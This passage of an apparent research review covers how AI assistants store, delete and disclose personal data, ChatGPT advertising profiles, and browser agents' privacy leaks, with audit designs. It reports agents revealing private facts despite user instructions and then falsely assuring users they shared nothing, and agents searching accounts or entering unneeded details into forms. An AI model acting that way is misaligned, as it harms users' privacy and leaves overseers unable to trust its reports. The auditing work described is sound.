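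Relying on the majority result can also hide real memory. If an assistant has stored a fact but reveals it in only 40 per cent of runs, a majority of three runs will detect it 35 per cent of the time. Yet even one disclosure in three attempts matters to a user worried about privacy. The concern is realistic, as Jarin and colleagues found some evidence that ChatGPT had stored 81 per cent of the personal attributes they gave it, but only 35 per cent of its answers to direct questions disclosed the attribute.

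### Canaries and open questions

An auditor can largely solve the guessing problem by planting a canary, a rare invented value, in a test account. An assistant might correctly guess that a user was born in the 1980s, but it would not guess the name of an invented village. A single appearance of that name is therefore meaningful, and the auditor no longer needs to see it in a majority of runs. If the assistant reveals the planted value in 40 per cent of runs, there is a 78 per cent chance that it will appear at least once in three runs.

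Jarin and colleagues built two personas, each with 83 attributes whose values were plausible but unusual, and kept these separate from the details used to register the accounts. They asked each chatbot whether it remembered an attribute and, if so, to "tell me exactly". They also set tasks that required the attribute without asking for it, and gave the model unfinished sentences to complete. These indirect prompts drew out less on average, but they revealed some health details and other sensitive facts that direct questions had missed, so an audit that uses only one wording will undercount what a chatbot can disclose.

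The same method would improve the browse arm. An auditor could create web pages about an invented sport and visit them without using the assistant. The next day, in a new tab, the auditor could ask an open question that does not name the sport, such as what the user likes to do at weekends. If the assistant named the sport, it could not have guessed the name or taken it from the question. The auditor would also have to rule out that the assistant found the name on another web page or by searching the auditor's own pages while answering.

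Canaries are less useful for measuring ordinary personalisation. They show that an assistant can retrieve a fact, but not whether it steers a rich user towards expensive hotels. An invented sport may also be too odd to affect a system's recommendations. Measuring influence requires realistic facts and a comparison between users.

### Mirrored users

In a mirrored test, two accounts ask the same questions and differ in one fact. The rich Californian's counterpart might be identical except that he loves chess. If Sider suggested riding to both men, the suggestion would have nothing to do with a profile. Changing one fact at a time also shows whether a suggestion reflects the user's interests or a stereotype, since an assistant might suggest polo to anyone who owned a private jet. Sun and colleagues found more unsupported claims about people who fitted common stereotypes than about people who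 defied them (45 per cent against 37).

Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) used this design inside OpenAI in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*. They replayed the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations, changing only the user's stored name. They left out later messages because a different first answer might have led the user to write something else.

Two answers to the same prompt can differ by chance, so the researchers compared many pairs of answers. They counted how often the difference followed a harmful stereotype, such as advising Mary to become a nurse and John a doctor, and subtracted how often it reversed the stereotype. If 30 pairs in 1,000 followed the stereotype and 28 reversed it, the net effect would be two in 1,000, and an auditor who counted only the 30 would overstate it fifteenfold. Across random English prompts, the rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below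 0.1 per cent. For stories written by an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, it exceeded 2 per cent. Individual users and audits with three runs cannot detect effects of this size.

Outside auditors cannot swap a name inside a company's system, but they can create separate accounts and measure how much results differ between identical ones. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017) included two identical accounts in every experiment, which ran the same searches at the same time. Any difference between their results had to come from something other than the user's profile, such as a company's trial of a new feature. The researchers could then look for differences larger than that baseline. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) planned many more duplicates, with 80 accounts for each persona, but failed verification checks prevented the team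 from creating about a quarter of them.

### Blind comparison of answers

An audit has to determine whether two answers differ in a way that matters. The holiday question had a simple test, whether the answer included at least one equestrian activity, but most personalisation is harder to score. A judge who knows which answer came from the rich user's account may see luxury in it that isn't there. Language models can judge answers at scale, but *Where the Evidence Lives* notes that changing only the order of the candidates can reverse a model's verdict.

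Zhang and colleagues deal with both problems in a system that decides whether an assistant should keep a memory. It generates one answer with the memory and one without, then shows them in random order, unlabelled, to a judge model. A second model, which is given the memory, checks whether the memory caused the difference. Without that check, an answer that was better by luck would count in the memory's favour.

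The system tests each memory with three kinds of question. If the memory is that the user loves riding, a relevant question would be a request for a holiday plan. An irrelevant one would be a request for a currency conversion, and any mention of horses in the answer would be a fault. The third kind changes an important detail, such as making the holiday for the user's sister, to test whether the assistant wrongly applies the user's tastes to her. The experiment on browser assistants used only relevant questions, so it could not distinguish an assistant that personalises usefully from one that brings up the user's interests at every opportunity.

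As an automatic filter, the system is only slightly better than storing everything. It matched users' own decisions about what to store 75 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for storing everything. The comparison method is more useful for auditing, because an auditor can average over many answers and does not need a correct verdict on each memory. The main obstacle is access. Zhang and colleagues could give the model a memory or withhold it, whereas an outsider has to use separate accounts or the vendor's memory switch, and must trust that the switch turns off everything the vendor says it does.

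## Advertising and other commercial uses of profiles

A profile that improves an assistant's answers can also earn money for the vendor that holds it. The vendor can use the profile to choose adverts inside the assistant. It can share identifiers, such as hashed email addresses, so that adverts reach the same people on other platforms. It can also use the underlying data to improve its products, mainly by training models. For example, someone who asks an assistant about mattresses might see a mattress advert under the answer or on television that evening, and the question might be used to train a later model.

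### Adverts in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 21 October it had extended them to 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The adverts carry a label and usually appear below an answer. OpenAI shows them to adults on the Free and low-cost Go plans.

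EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how ChatGPT's advertising system finds an advert. The system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, then looks for adverts that closely match them. A language model also interprets the chat and suggests adverts. If several adverts qualify, OpenAI considers their relevance and the advertisers' bids, among other factors.

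A personalisation setting determines whether ChatGPT can use stored information to choose adverts. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the system always uses the current chat and basic details such as general location and language. With personalisation on, it can also use past chats, memory and the user's reactions to earlier adverts. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe might see an advert for tomato sauce with the setting off, and one for vegan cheese with it on.

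Sources differ on whether ChatGPT personalises adverts by default. *ChatGPT Now Has Ads. Here's What That Actually Means for Your Privacy* (2026), a post on the small blog Intelligibberish, reported at the American launch that personalisation was on unless users turned it off. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* later reported that OpenAI would ask people to opt in first. Both may be right, since OpenAI's rules vary by country. In October, OpenAI still listed personalised adverts as unavailable in Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein).

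OpenAI does not list browsing history among the signals it uses to choose adverts, but web pages can still enter a chat. ChatGPT's Chrome extension can read open tabs (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages*). If the user has enabled browser history, ChatGPT can also refer to recently visited pages (Tom's Guide, 2026, *ChatGPT just got a major upgrade*). For example, a question about a hotel's page creates a conversation about that hotel, and past conversations can inform later adverts. OpenAI does not explain in its advertising guidance whether it removes page text, or memories drawn from a connected Gmail account, before choosing an advert.

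OpenAI keeps adverts away from conversations about health, mental health and politics. This rule governs where adverts appear, but leaves open whether a remembered health problem could influence an advert beside a recipe. OpenAI also shows no adverts to users it identifies as under 18. It identifies them partly by estimating age from the topics people discuss and the times they use ChatGPT, so this protection involves profiling.

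### Current question or stored profile?

A mattress advert under a question about mattresses is not evidence of a profile, because the question alone could have prompted it. Advertisers cannot easily tell whether a profile was used either. *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI's system writes the queries it matches to adverts, that advertisers cannot see these queries, and that OpenAI plans no reports on individual prompts. Users can ask why they are seeing an advert, but the explanation comes from the company being audited.

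Adverts unrelated to the current chat would be better evidence. An auditor could open three accounts, spend a week asking about sailing holidays on two of them, then turn personalisation off on one of those two. The auditor would then ask the same 200 questions about other subjects on all three accounts, each in a new chat. An invented sport would not work as the topic here, because nobody advertises it.

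Suppose sailing adverts appeared 12 times on the account with personalisation on, three times on the one with it off, and twice on the account with no sailing history. If each appearance were independent, chance would produce a gap as large as that between 12 and three only about 3 per cent of the time, which would be decent evidence that stored information affected the adverts. But the appearances may not be independent, because all 12 could come from one sailing company's campaign. The auditor would therefore need many accounts, run at the same time and in the same place.

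Memory can also affect an advert indirectly. If ChatGPT remembers the sailing and mentions boats in an answer about packing, an advert for deck shoes matches both the profile and the current chat. The auditor should therefore save the answers and separately analyse those that mention sailing. The accounts also need email addresses that no shop has on file, because advertisers can use their own customer data to target adverts.

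### What advertisers know already

A shop can upload its customers' email addresses, phone numbers or Google advertising IDs, and OpenAI matches them to ChatGPT users. OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign* explains that the shop can then show a campaign only to those users, exclude them, or multiply its maximum bid for them by 0.1 to 10. With a maximum bid of $1 and a multiplier of five, a shop could bid up to $5 to show an ad to a past customer. The multiplier doesn't change the price the customer sees.

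OpenAI requires at least 25,000 matched users before an advertiser can target a list or adjust bids for it, which should prevent a campaign aimed at one named person. Advertisers can use smaller lists only to exclude people. OpenAI does not show advertisers which users matched.

Under its *EU privacy policy*, OpenAI may also receive information from advertisers about people's purchases and use it to make adverts more relevant. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* (2026), OpenAI first described this exchange explicitly in its US privacy policy of 30 April 2026. The tools for sending the data include a pixel (code that a shop adds to its website) and a connection through which the shop's server can report sales directly.

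Feedbagel's *Technical breakdown of OpenAI's ChatGPT advertising platform and attribution system* summarises an outside analysis of this traffic. The analyst found code on merchants' sites that reported product views to OpenAI, and encrypted tokens that linked these reports to clicks on adverts. The summary is a weak source, but the design it describes is common in online advertising. OpenAI can therefore receive records of people's browsing on shopping sites even if they don't use a browser assistant. Its statement that adverts use "information that stays within ChatGPT" covers what OpenAI withholds from advertisers, but not what advertisers send to OpenAI.

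### Finding the same people elsewhere

OpenAI also advertises on other companies' platforms. To reach particular people, it shares cookie IDs, IP addresses, and hashed email addresses or phone numbers with social networks and large advertising platforms. It may also share that someone uses the free version or has visited a page about one of its products. A free user might then see an advert for a paid plan on a social network. OpenAI states that it does not share conversations or uploaded files for this purpose.

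OpenAI stated in its policy before the 2026 revision that it did not engage in targeted advertising, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026). The trade site The Keyword reported that OpenAI now turns on marketing cookies by default for free users, who can opt out, and exempts Plus and Enterprise subscribers.

OpenAI promises never to sell user data to advertisers, but this promise covers less than many users would assume. OpenAI says advertisers never receive email or IP addresses, while its marketing partners receive IP addresses and hashed emails. EMARKETER's *OpenAI expands user data sharing as ChatGPT ad ambitions grow* called the new data-sharing policy a departure from the promise. That seems too strong, since OpenAI is the advertiser in this arrangement.

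Retargeting, or showing further adverts to people who have already seen or clicked one, is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's position that advertisers receive only totals. The advertising company StackAdapt announced on 27 October 2026 that its clients could use streaming television and ordinary websites to retarget people who had viewed their ChatGPT adverts. Rijo (2026), in *StackAdapt lets advertisers retarget ChatGPT ad viewers on CTV and display*, points out that a click takes a person to the advertiser's website, where the advertiser can record the visit, but a view happens entirely inside ChatGPT. StackAdapt did not explain how it identifies viewers.

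To retarget an advert's viewers, some company has to know which people or devices saw it. OpenAI might do this matching itself, or StackAdapt might estimate it from other data. How the matching is done matters because OpenAI chose the advert to fit the conversation. A list of people who saw a mattress advert is therefore roughly a list of people who discussed mattresses or whose profiles suggested an interest in them.

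Other advertising companies have joined the system. Oliveira and colleagues cite a Reuters report that OpenAI ran a pilot with Criteo, an advertising technology company, among free users in the United States in early 2026. In November, The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reported that advertisers were using Magnite's and PubMatic's software to set budgets, bid and upload adverts. These reports show how advertisers buy space in ChatGPT, but do not show that the intermediaries receive chats or browsing records.

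### Microsoft, Meta and Perplexity

Microsoft has introduced advertising in Copilot too. *Tracking Conversations* found that Copilot's website sent cookies belonging to Microsoft's advertising tag to a Bing address. Microsoft's advertising business can therefore receive a record of visits to Copilot. The finding does not show whether chats or the pages a person reads in Edge affect which adverts appear.

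Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI to target adverts on its other services, including Facebook and Instagram. The policy covered chats but not pages read in a browser. Where the policy applied, Meta offered no opt-out. Meta owns both the assistant and the advertising business, so it can use the chats this way without involving a third party.

Perplexity has been less consistent. Its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, told the podcast TBPN in April 2025 that one reason to build a browser was to learn what users did outside Perplexity's app. He argued that shopping and travel revealed much more about a person than work questions did, and that the resulting profile might support adverts. But the Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Perplexity was phasing adverts out because they could make users doubt its answers.

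The interview is evidence of a plan to profile people from browsing data, not of what Comet later did. The hashed email addresses that Perplexity's website sent to Singular don't establish whether the plan was carried out either, because a company that sells no adverts might share them to measure its own marketing.

### Testing the case for adverts

OpenAI argues that adverts pay for free access, help people find useful products and leave conversations private. *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (OpenAI, 2026) put advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August, and ChatGPT's weekly users at more than a billion. This revenue supports the case for adverts, but not necessarily for personalised ones, since OpenAI does not report how much extra revenue the stored profiles bring in. Free users can refuse adverts, but they then get fewer messages and lose tools such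 as image generation.

On relevance, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and few dismissals, but gave no figures. Few dismissals could mean that people found the adverts useful or that they did not notice them. OpenAI also cites an online shop that earned three times what it spent on adverts over 28 days. One successful campaign is little evidence of whether users benefited, or whether the user's current question alone would have been enough to choose the advert.

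The privacy claim is better supported if it is read narrowly, as a claim about selling conversations. The traffic studies did not find OpenAI selling them, but intercepted traffic could not have revealed a payment. The leak of ChatGPT conversation titles to Google Analytics shows that a company can disclose what people discuss without selling it.

Users may also give advertisers information directly. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced a test of Sponsored Agents, which people can talk to after clicking an advert. Under OpenAI's general rule, an advertiser sees only the messages a person sends to it directly. But someone used to confiding in ChatGPT may be just as open with a shop's agent in the same app.

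OpenAI also promises that adverts do not influence answers. It keeps advert selection separate from the system that writes replies, which makes direct interference less likely but does not show whether answers are biased. A blind comparison of answers from free accounts with and without adverts would test the promise better, provided both groups had the same model and tools.

### Training on what people browse

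Unlike advertising, training uses data to change a model that many people share, and it need not involve a profile of anyone. ChatGPT Atlas had a separate setting for training on pages a person visited, which OpenAI left off by default. Even with the setting on, OpenAI excluded pages whose owners had blocked its training crawler, GPTBot.

Even if users refused training on their browsing through the separate setting, allowing training on their chats let OpenAI train on pages they attached in the sidebar and on browser memories that informed those chats. A user could therefore contribute a page by asking a question about it. The distinction was defensible, since attaching a page is a deliberate act, but users had to understand two similar-sounding settings.

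According to the University of Michigan's *AI Privacy News Roundup* (2026), Anthropic changed its policy in August 2025 to train on consumer chats unless users opted out, and extended retention from the usual 30 days to five years for those who did not. Many people may leave such a setting unchanged. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 211 chatbot users in which only 7 per cent had opted out of training. Some of the rest may have been happy to contribute, but many participants misunderstood what opting out or requesting deletion would do.

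## What acting agents reveal to the websites they visit

An agent sends personal data to websites as well as to its vendor. To book a hotel, it has to type the guest's name and card number into the hotel's website. It may also have many personal details that the hotel does not need, because the user mentioned them in the request or an earlier chat, or connected an email account that contains them. The website and any trackers on the page can record what the agent types and clicks, just as they can for a human visitor.

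### Eight agents shopping for shoes

*Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues, 2025) tested eight products in autumn 2025, using 15 measurements that covered five factors: the agent's components, its defences against unsafe websites, cross-site tracking, its responses to consent and permission requests, and the personal data it gave away. The study counted a problem only if someone using the underlying browser without the agent would have avoided it.

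The researchers found 30 vulnerabilities, with at least two in every product. They counted seven of these only because the agent's model runs on a company's servers, as most assistants' models do. Another nine concern an outdated browser or missing security warnings. The remaining 14 involve tracking, consent and personal data.

To test the agents' decisions, the researchers asked each one to find the cheapest shoes on a shop page. The shop page linked to pages on two other domains, one ordinary and one with the feature under test, such as a cookie banner. The user had never mentioned those domains, so the agent had no reason to assume the user trusted them.

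To test how the agents handled personal data, the team invented a woman called Sarah, with an email address, a ZIP code and a login. Where a product allowed it, they put her details in its personalisation settings, a connected Gmail account, an earlier chat or the browser's saved data. One shoe page showed the price and offered a discount for filling in a form, while another hid the price until the visitor filled it in.

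| Agent | Vulnerabilities | Response to cookie banners | Personal details entered in forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director | 7 | Closed, bypassed or rejected | Email, ZIP code, login, age, gender, sexual orientation, race, card number |
| Browser Use | 5 | Accepted, in some or all tests depending on the browser | None, but it was given none |
| Claude Computer Use | 4 | Accepted if the page withheld its content | As Director, except the card number |
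| ChatGPT Agent | 4 | Accepted if the page withheld its content | A ZIP code, once |
| Amazon Nova Act | 4 | Accepted if the banner hid or replaced the content | None |
| Claude for Chrome | 2 | Ignored or rejected | Age and ZIP code, if the page required them |
| Comet | 2 | Blocked the banner | None |
| Google Project Mariner | 2 | Consulted the user | None |

Director and the two Claude products took Sarah's details from an earlier chat message. Claude Computer Use also wrote that it would enter her card number, but a safety override stopped it. Sarah's message included the username and password she used "for most sites". An agent might have read this as permission to log in, but that would not explain why it gave a shoe shop her race or sexual orientation.

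ChatGPT Agent worked out a ZIP code from an IP address. Its browser runs on OpenAI's servers, so the ZIP code may have been that of a data centre rather than the user's.

Storage partitioning limits tracking by keeping a tracker's cookies separate for each website that contains it. A tracker that sets an identifier on a shoe shop's site therefore cannot read it on a news site. Nova Act and Browser Use partitioned storage less than Chrome does. Director kept cookies and other data between tasks without telling users or letting them delete it. Comet did better than Chrome because its built-in blocker stopped the analytics services in the test.

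The researchers reported 13 problems to the vendors, none of them about cookie banners or tracking. By publication, they listed only one as patched, Comet's missing warnings about phishing sites. Director's makers dismissed all four reports about their product, although they had updated its outdated browser by then. OpenAI dismissed the report it received, Amazon and Google were investigating theirs, and Browser Use had not replied. Three of the 13 reports concerned personal data entered in forms. Director's makers dismissed one of these, and Anthropic had asked for more information about the other two.

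### How websites track agents

Agents may encounter more trackers than simpler automated browsers do. For *Beyond the Landing Page*, Sakib, Akram and colleagues (2026) sent two agents to 2,000 popular websites and then had a conventional crawler revisit the same addresses. The agents recorded 1.5 to 1.7 times as many tracking organisations as the crawler did. The gap was especially wide on pages with consent systems, where an agent built on Browser Use often accepted tracking, after which more third-party scripts loaded. The researchers had told the agents to dismiss anything that obstructed the page, which may have encouraged them to click "accept".

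The study also compared the agents with 26 people. The agents encountered 82 to 87 per cent of the tracking organisations that the people had encountered on the same pages, but only about half of those the agents encountered also appeared in the people's visits. An agent may therefore expose its user to additional trackers, although some of the difference could arise because the visits took place weeks apart and websites change their advertising partners.

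A website can also recognise that its visitor is an agent. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven agents with 56 students as they used a test site to book flights, shop and post in a forum. The agents' mouse pointers jumped straight to each target, and several agents pasted text instead of typing it. A classifier using such behaviour distinguished the agents from people and from each other almost perfectly. Its F1 score (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect) fell to between 0.63 and 0.80 on a type of task missing from its training data.

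Most of the agents that ran on the user's computer also revealed the computer's real screen size and other technical details. Together, these details form a browser fingerprint. This can help a tracker recognise a returning visitor without cookies, so browsing through an agent does not make the user anonymous.

### Details the task did not need

*SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) studied whether agents disclose information that a task does not require. Its shopping requests, written for invented people, mix necessary details with unnecessary ones. In one, a person who needs cheap glucose test strips also mentions a divorce. An agent could reveal the divorce by typing it into Amazon's search box or by clicking on products for divorced people.

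The team ran 180 tasks on Amazon and eBay, using two agent frameworks and three OpenAI models, for a total of 1,080 runs. Another model checked each step for unnecessary disclosures. The paper reports that agents disclosed five times as much through behaviour, such as clicks and filters, as through typed text.

That ratio comes from Browser Use running GPT-4o on Amazon, which made 905 disclosures through behaviour and 182 through text. On eBay, the same framework and model disclosed more through text, by 58 to 28. Behaviour exceeded text in the other ten combinations of website, framework and model, so the finding that agents disclose more through behaviour is fairly secure, but the size of the gap varied enormously. These figures cover only explicit disclosures. Adding cases in which a website would have to infer the fact raises the Amazon totals to 950 for behaviour and 507 for text, a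 ratio of less than two to one.

Many of the disclosures were also minor. The person buying test strips said they wanted Bluetooth strips that would connect to their iPhone. The researchers classed this as irrelevant, so an agent that clicked on Bluetooth strips counted as oversharing, though many shoppers would think it had followed their wishes. Roh and colleagues note that the models generally kept health information out of their searches but included lifestyle preferences.

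Removing the irrelevant details before the agent started raised task success by up to 17.9 percentage points, from 82.1 to 100 per cent on one set of Amazon tasks. This suggests that privacy need not make an agent less useful. But the largest gains came from Browser Use, for which a task counted as successful if the agent's own model reported success. Removing preferences also made the task easier by leaving the agent with fewer requirements to meet.

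Telling the agent not to use irrelevant information did not help. In a small test with 13 invented people, disclosures rose from 58.9 to 86.0 per 100 actions after the researchers added that instruction.

The team also tried ten requests by hand on three commercial products, in an evaluation that Brave's *Privacy risks of agentic oversharing on the Web* dates to September 2025. Atlas and Brave's agent disclosed no irrelevant information. Comet pasted a forwarded email, including a history of abuse, into the search box of a therapist directory. Brave makes a competing agent, and its staff helped to write both this study and the one by Ukani and colleagues, which found that Comet entered none of Sarah's details. Comet's results may differ between the studies because the forwarded email was part of the request itself, while Sarah's details were in settings, accounts and earlier chats.

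### The limits of giving an agent less

Giving an agent less information protects privacy only if the agent still has what the website asks for. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a form requests something the user has left out. Suppose someone returning a purchase gives an agent the item's name, the date and the reason, but the form also asks for an order number. A person might leave the field blank, but an agent that can open the user's shopping account may look up the number, read other private records on the way and enter some of those in the form too.

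The researchers tested three agent frameworks on job applications, returns, travel bookings and medical forms. The average disclosure score on completed tasks was about 37 per cent. This score is roughly the share of off-limits information that reached the form, partly weighted by sensitivity, not the share of runs in which something leaked. The disclosed information included details about other people, such as travelling companions. The test forms encouraged users to add optional details, so the score is not an estimate for ordinary websites. When the forms were neutral and the agents had all the necessary information, they made no unauthorised disclosures.

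Missing information did not always lead to disclosure. In the job application, three models invented an email address, which protected the user's privacy but spoiled the application. Strict instructions about which sources to open and which fields to fill in reduced disclosure in most scenarios, but average task success fell to about 30 per cent.

A separate check just before submission worked better. It removed optional entries that the user's document did not support, which cut disclosure by more than 96 per cent without reducing task success. However, the agent had already read private records by then, and the check did not remove private details that the agent had put in a required field.

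These results are compatible with those of Roh and colleagues. Users can safely avoid mentioning a divorce when they ask an agent to order test strips, but if they leave out an order number that the shop requires, the agent may look through their account for it.

### Facts carried between websites

An agent that visits two websites can carry information from one to the other, despite the browser's same-origin policy. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, describe how this can happen without an attack when a user asks an agent to summarise a page and put the summary in a text box on that page. If the page embeds content from another site, the agent may include that content in the summary and so pass it to the site hosting the page.

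An agent's choices can also reveal information about its user. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 tasks, six recent models and simple websites built for the study. In one task, an agent finds the user's name on a trade union's membership list, then registers the user for a community event on another website. That website offers registration through several organisations, including the union, or without one. Every option works equally well, and the user has told the agent not to give any website their personal details. Agents that had read the user's affiliation still chose the matching organisation in 90.3 per cent of sessions.

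Across all tasks, agents chose the option that matched the private fact in 61.1 per cent of the 7,630 sessions in which they had visited the first website. To rule out guessing and fixed preferences, the researchers varied the fact, shuffled the options and ran further sessions without the first website. Agents chose the general option 87.2 per cent of the time in the sessions without the first website, compared with 31.2 per cent when they had visited it.

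A website could learn a lot from such a choice. When a different fact applied, agents chose any given specific option in only 1.2 per cent of sessions. Suppose a website offers five specific options and considers each equally likely to describe the user. If an agent that has read the fact clicks one of them, the probability that it is the right one rises from 20 per cent to about 93:

- Agent chooses an option that applies: 0.2 × 0.611 ≈ 0.122
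- Agent chooses it although it does not apply: 0.8 × 0.012 ≈ 0.010
- Probability that it applies: 0.122 ÷ (0.122 + 0.010) ≈ 0.93

Agents rarely revealed where a user banked or received medical care, but often revealed occupations, subscription levels and security settings. They were more likely to disclose a fact if the first task had required them to use it.

The users in these tests had asked for privacy, and the general option would have completed the task. This weakens the objection that a good assistant should choose a relevant option, such as the collection for clinicians that a doctor looking for professional resources may well prefer. In 1,383 sessions, the agent noted before reaching the second website that it would not share what it had learned, but it still revealed the fact in 56.7 per cent of them.

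### Why an agent's assurance is not evidence

Agents in the *AgentTell* experiment disclosed a private fact in 4,663 sessions. In 34.5 per cent of these, the agent's final message told the user it had disclosed no personal details or account information. In one case, Claude opened a help guide for the user's subscription plan, then said it had "only used that information internally to pick the correct guide", although the website had logged which guide it opened.

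The agent may have counted only the facts it typed or stated as disclosures. Whatever the cause, an auditor cannot use the agent's account as evidence of what it shared. The same applies to the notes an agent writes while it works, since agents often promised privacy in them and then disclosed information.

Auditors need to record what reaches the website. On a test site they control, they can save every form entry and request. On other sites, they can record the agent's actions and the browser's outgoing traffic. Searching those records for a planted email address will find it if the agent typed it, but won't show that the agent disclosed the user's occupation by clicking on a clinicians' page. To detect that, auditors need to compare the results with control runs in which the agent has never seen the occupation.

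## What users can control, and designs that collect less

Most assistants with memory have a settings page where users can read and delete stored facts. The page protects users only if the list is complete and the assistant stops using deleted facts. *FORGETMENOT*, a study of chatbot memory by Jarin and colleagues, tested both conditions in June and July 2026. Some products did badly, though weaknesses in the study make it hard to tell how badly.

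### Testing the memory page

The researchers opened free accounts with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, a companion app. They also considered Perplexity and Meta AI, but both dropped long-term memory during the study. For each product they used two invented people, whose 83 attributes ranged from favourite food to Social Security number.

In one version of the experiment, the invented person mentioned these facts in ordinary chats about tasks such as drafting an email, and never asked the assistant to remember anything. In the other, the person pasted in a document containing phrases such as "remember this", then asked for a summary or a rewrite. This second version simulates a user who wants help with a document but doesn't intend to save its contents.

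The researchers then questioned the assistants under three memory settings, with chats and memory kept, with only the chats deleted, and with both deleted. They waited 48 hours after each deletion because vendors warn that deletion can take time. With three repeats of each test, the study came to about 3,800 sessions.

The next table covers the setting where the researchers had deleted the chats but kept the memory. They counted an attribute as stored if it appeared on the memory page or if the assistant disclosed it even once in answer to a direct question, so the count is generous. The figures are percentages of the 83 attributes, and the last two columns refer to ordinary chats.

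| Assistant | Stored, ordinary chats | Stored, pasted text | Listed on memory page | Recovered by specific questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7 | 84.3 | 39.8 | 71.1 |
| Replika | about 59 | about 47 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Copilot | 39.8 | 65.1 | 0 | 34.9 |
| Gemini | 33.7 | 44.6 | 0 | 30.1 |
| Claude | 31.3 | 47.0 | 25.3 | 25.3 |

Claude stored the least after ordinary chats, but it stored every financial attribute. Pasted text led four of the five products to store more, and Claude began to keep email addresses, phone numbers and legal names. A browser assistant might make the same mistake with web pages, which also contain phrases like "remember this", but the study did not test that.

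On average, specific questions recovered 21 percentage points more than the memory page listed, but the assistants differed considerably. Gemini and Copilot listed nothing, so everything they disclosed counts as hidden. ChatGPT's page listed 33 of the 67 attributes it had stored. Claude's gap was zero because specific questions happened to recover the same number of attributes as its page listed, but the page included only 21 of the 26 attributes that all the methods together found.

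On average, asking "What do you remember about me?" revealed only slightly more than reading the page, and 19 percentage points less than asking about one attribute at a time. Gemini and Copilot listed none of the attributes on their pages but disclosed 17 and 18 per cent of them when asked. ChatGPT and Claude disclosed less when asked than their pages showed.

These gaps do not prove that the vendors keep a second, secret memory, because the researchers had only just deleted the chats and some of the facts may have come from copies that had not yet disappeared. Either way, users cannot delete an entry that the page does not show.

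### What survived deletion

The following table shows how often the assistants disclosed the right fact when asked directly, first with memory kept and then with everything deleted. The last column averages all tests after deletion, including indirect prompts. The figures are percentages of answers, not of attributes.

| Assistant | Ordinary chats, memory kept | Ordinary chats, all deleted | Pasted text, memory kept | Pasted text, all deleted | All tests after deletion |
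|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0 | 26.7 | 45.5 | 28.3 | 17.8 |
| Replika | about 26 | 13.4 | about 21 | 17.8 | 15.4 |
| Copilot | 24.8 | 23.8 | 33.3 | 1.9 | 10.4 |
| Gemini | 10.3 | 0.0 | 21.4 | 7.9 | 3.7 |
| Claude | 10.1 | 0.6 | 19.4 | 5.0 | 2.1 |

Jarin and colleagues conclude that deletion greatly reduces disclosure but does not end it. That fits Claude and Gemini, but for ChatGPT after ordinary chats, deletion removed only about a quarter of the correct answers. ChatGPT could still report that one persona had ulcerative colitis, was estranged from their parents and had been approved for a work visa.

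Copilot's results are the strangest, because deletion made almost no difference after ordinary chats but removed nearly everything after pasted text. Copilot may handle the two kinds of memory differently, or a deletion request may have failed on one or two accounts. The study used only two personas, which is too few to distinguish these explanations.

The option to delete all of Gemini's memories was unavailable, so the researchers repeated the steps they had used to delete its chats. The drop from 10.3 per cent to zero may therefore be due more to the passage of time than to any further deletion. The two-day wait may also have been too short, since Google warns that Gemini may take days to reflect the deletion of an email or photo from a connected app.

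A language model, GPT-4.1, judged the answers by comparing them with the correct values. Its judgements matched human labels on 99 per cent of a sample of 500. The 1 per cent error rate is larger than Claude's 0.6 per cent disclosure rate, so Claude may have disclosed nothing in that test, but judging errors cannot explain ChatGPT's 26.7 per cent.

Lucky guesses might explain part of it. In the pasted-text version, ChatGPT's disclosures after deletion were mainly about sexual orientation, relationship status, alcohol use and household, which have only a few likely answers. The researchers chose unusual values and used GPT-2, an old model, to check that the wording was improbable. But a value with improbable wording can still be easy to guess once the question names the attribute.

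A control account, newly opened and never given the deleted facts, would largely show whether they still affect the assistant's answers. The auditor would ask the same questions on both accounts on the same days. Suppose the assistant gives the right relationship status in 50 of 100 answers on the account with deleted data, and in 45 of 100 on the control account. Nearly all of those correct answers are guesses. If it names the right illness 30 times on the first account and never on the control, the information about the illness almost certainly survived deletion. The auditor has to compare each attribute separately, because an average would mix guesses with retained data.

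Scoring each invented persona's answers against the other persona's facts would give a rough baseline from the existing data. If ChatGPT's answers about one persona include details that are true only of the other, those details are guesses.

The assistants in the study also learned every fact from chats, not browsing data, so the results apply to a browser assistant only if it uses the same memory as the chatbot. Paid accounts may behave differently, and OpenAI was changing how ChatGPT's memory worked that summer.

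### Stored facts in outgoing email

Gemini was the only one of the five assistants that would send emails by itself during the experiments, so the researchers used it to test whether information stored in memory could reach another person. In 31.9 per cent of attempts, the email contained the fact the researchers were looking for, although nobody had mentioned it in that conversation. Of the 83 attributes, 59 leaked at least once, including a home address, a mother's maiden name and treatment after a miscarriage.

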